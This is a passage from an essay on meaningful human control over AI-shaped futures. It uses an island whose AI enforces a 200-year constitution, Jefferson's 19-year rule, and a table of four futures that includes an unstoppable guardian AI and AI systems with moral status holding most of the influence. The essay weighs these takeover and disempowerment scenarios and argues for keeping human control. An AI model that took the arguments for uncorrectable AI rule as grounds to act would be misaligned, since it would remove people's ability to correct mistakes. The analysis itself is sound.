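The system tracks the founders' reasons very well. If they had cared only about food, it would have allowed the houses. Its behavior also traces to people who understood what they were building and accepted that others might blame them for it. They are dead, but responsibility can still trace back to their earlier choice, as with the drunk driver. So the island meets both original conditions, although the people living there cannot change a planning rule.

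Whether the island is under meaningful human control therefore depends on which group and which date we mean. Judged by tracking and tracing alone, the founders in year 1 have control over what happens in year 120, but the islanders alive in year 120 do not. Chin and colleagues already insist on specifying who has control and at what level. Over centuries the date matters too, because a group can keep its name while all its members change, as "the islanders" may between year 1 and year 120.

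If the standard also requires a power to intervene, even the founders fail it once they have handed over enforcement. If they regret the farmland rule in year 5, they can't change it either. The exception for actions that nobody can call back doesn't help them, because nobody can foresee the effects of a rule over two centuries.

Thomas Jefferson thought that no generation had the right to bind later ones. The *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (1789) argues that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it but not restrict how later generations use it. To work out how long a generation's decisions should bind, Jefferson used French mortality tables and found that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead within 18 years and 8 months. Rounding up, he concluded that every constitution and law expires after 19 years. Under that rule, the island's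 constitution would have needed renewing ten times during its 200 years.

Jefferson also considered the objection that a power of repeal would leave later people just as free. He replied that factions, bribery and unequal representation get in the way of repeal, so a law that expires is easier to deal with than one that must be repealed. The islanders have neither expiry nor a power of repeal. Jefferson's rule also depends on people dying. If medicine stopped ageing, as MacAskill thinks AI might make possible, most of those who had agreed to a law might never die, in which case the law would never expire.

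Madison disagreed with Jefferson. According to the Federalist Society's *The Earth Belongs to the Living*, he argued that living people who benefit from improvements made by the dead, such as the Constitution, owe a debt for them. The islanders do owe the founders something for 120 years of elections, and that is a good reason to think carefully before changing their constitution. But it doesn't explain why they should be unable to change it.

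A better design would lock in less. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest an institution that resists every change except those from a few approved sources, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. The AI system would protect the elections and let the voters decide about the fields. MacAskill's proposals in Forethought's *Better Futures* include "explicitly temporary commitments", which come close to Jefferson's idea. The American founders included a way to amend the Constitution, which later Americans used to abolish slavery and give women the vote. An AI system that enforced the original text and allowed no amendments would have prevented both changes.

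The voters might still want to abolish elections. If the system stopped them, it would be limiting the people of year 120 to protect those of year 140. That seems justified, because otherwise one generation could take control from all the later ones, just as the founders did. But it means even the better design restricts what living people can choose.

The founders could also have avoided the conflict by making sure that nobody ever wanted the houses. MacAskill expects that a dictatorship with advanced AI would probably have a contented population, because the rulers could design people to support it. *The Choice Transition* quotes C.S. Lewis, who argued that if one age had the power to make its descendants what it pleases, they would be weaker, however wonderful their machines, because the earlier age had "pre-ordained how they are to use them". An islander whom the AI system brought up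 to love fields might sincerely vote against the houses, so the vote alone would not show that the islanders were in control.

### Four futures

The table below applies the standard to four possible futures, with the general public as the group and a hundred years from now as the date. The verdicts are extrapolations from the standard with a power to intervene added, and none of the authors discussed here proposed them.

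| Future | Tracking | Tracing | Power to intervene | Does the public have control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ruler with obedient AI | Follows the ruler's reasons, and the public's only if the ruler shares them | Leads to the ruler | The ruler has it | No, but the ruler does |
| A guardian AI that nobody can stop | May follow what people ought to want, but not a wish to switch it off | Leads to its makers, who may be dead | Nobody has it | No |
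| Competition that nobody steers | Each system follows its owner, but the overall direction follows nobody's reasons | Leads to an owner for each system, but to nobody for the whole | Owners can stop their own systems, but rivals replace them | No |
| Elected bodies that can revise what AI does | Follows the public's reasons as far as elections express them | Leads to officials, if they understand the systems | The public has it through elections, if it can afford to use it | Yes, if those conditions hold |

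Only the guardian AI clearly disenfranchises humanity in Bales's sense. The ruler is human, so humanity keeps its influence even though nearly every individual has lost theirs. An assessor who looked only for *human* control would approve of the ruler and might prefer that future to one with a kind guardian, though most of the ruler's subjects would probably disagree.

The third future, which Assadi calls an *evolutionary future*, can come about without anyone seizing power. Competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen, as it did with farming. In one example, the digital minds in a society change to suit their work and, in the extreme case, lose the ability to have conscious experiences because it doesn't help them compete. Assadi names three things that could prevent such a future: a world government, strong coordination between states, or defences so strong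 that each community can ignore its rivals.

If only a world government, coordination between states or strong enough defences could prevent an evolutionary future, the probability of that future is at least the chance that all three will be missing. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is an 80 per cent chance that no world government forms, a 70 per cent chance that states fail to coordinate without one, and a 50 per cent chance that defences are too weak if both are missing. The minimum is then 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 28 per cent. Assadi doesn't argue for a particular figure, but shows that one would need to be very confident about at least one of the three to dismiss the possibility of an evolutionary future.

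Assadi doubts that people's apparent freedom from competitive pressures today will last. Many countries keep laws and customs that put them at a disadvantage. Most people now live far above subsistence, which leaves room for choices that bring no advantage, but growth in wealth per person may eventually stop. Technology also changes so quickly that competition has little time to eliminate institutions poorly suited to it.

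This is a serious problem for the fourth future, because elected bodies can revise what AI does only if rivals don't punish them for it. Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* argues that if unsteered evolution leads towards disaster, people could avoid it only by creating a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. But a would-be ruler also needs a singleton. *The Choice Transition* is more hopeful, arguing that a liberal democracy with well-informed voters could steer events, as could many people with different preferences if they coordinated well enough. Treaties that the parties can verify, and that expire unless renewed, would be a cautious way to start.

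### Is this control worth keeping?

People have often used control badly. MacAskill lists purges from the crusade against the Cathars, which killed about 200,000 people, to those of Stalin and Pol Pot. It is not regrettable when a cruel dictator loses control of a country to something better. In a profile based on the work of Kulveit and colleagues, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours acknowledges that people might flourish in a society that benevolent AI systems manage and fundamentally control, or might one day decide to leave the future to AI systems they regard as worthy descendants.

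Such AI systems might also have claims of their own. Bales considers a mixed civilisation in which AI systems have moral status and greatly outnumber people. It might then be fair for them to have most of the influence, just as it is for a large majority to have more votes than a small minority. Bales adds that this would not make it a good idea to create such a civilisation. Assadi leaves open whether an evolutionary future would be bad, since a future can be worth having even if nobody chose it.

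These arguments show that a good future doesn't by definition need human control, but it is much harder to know in advance that a particular future without it will be good. The island's founders were well-meaning and mostly right, but their one bad rule still left families crowded into flats next to empty fields. A guardian AI would have to be right about many more things, for much longer, and nobody could correct it. Human control lets people later correct mistakes that they cannot yet see, including moral ones. MacAskill mentions Max Planck's suggestion that science advances as older generations die and people with better views replace them, and wonders whether moral progress works the same way. If it does, locking in today's values would stop it.

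Keeping control is also easier to undo than giving it up, which may be permanent. The campaign essay Keep the Future Human proposes hard global limits that would hold AI's general capability to about the human level, and points out that humanity could still decide to go further once it had strong safety guarantees. In the meantime, though, people may die of diseases that a more capable AI would have cured. Later people would also have to be able to lift the limits, which would otherwise bind them as a 200-year constitution would.

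80,000 Hours mainly worries that people will hand over control without meaning to, in a way few of them would endorse. A deliberate handover would be better, but even if everyone alive voted for a guardian AI, they would be consenting only for themselves. To give their grandchildren the same choice, they would have to leave them a way to take control back.
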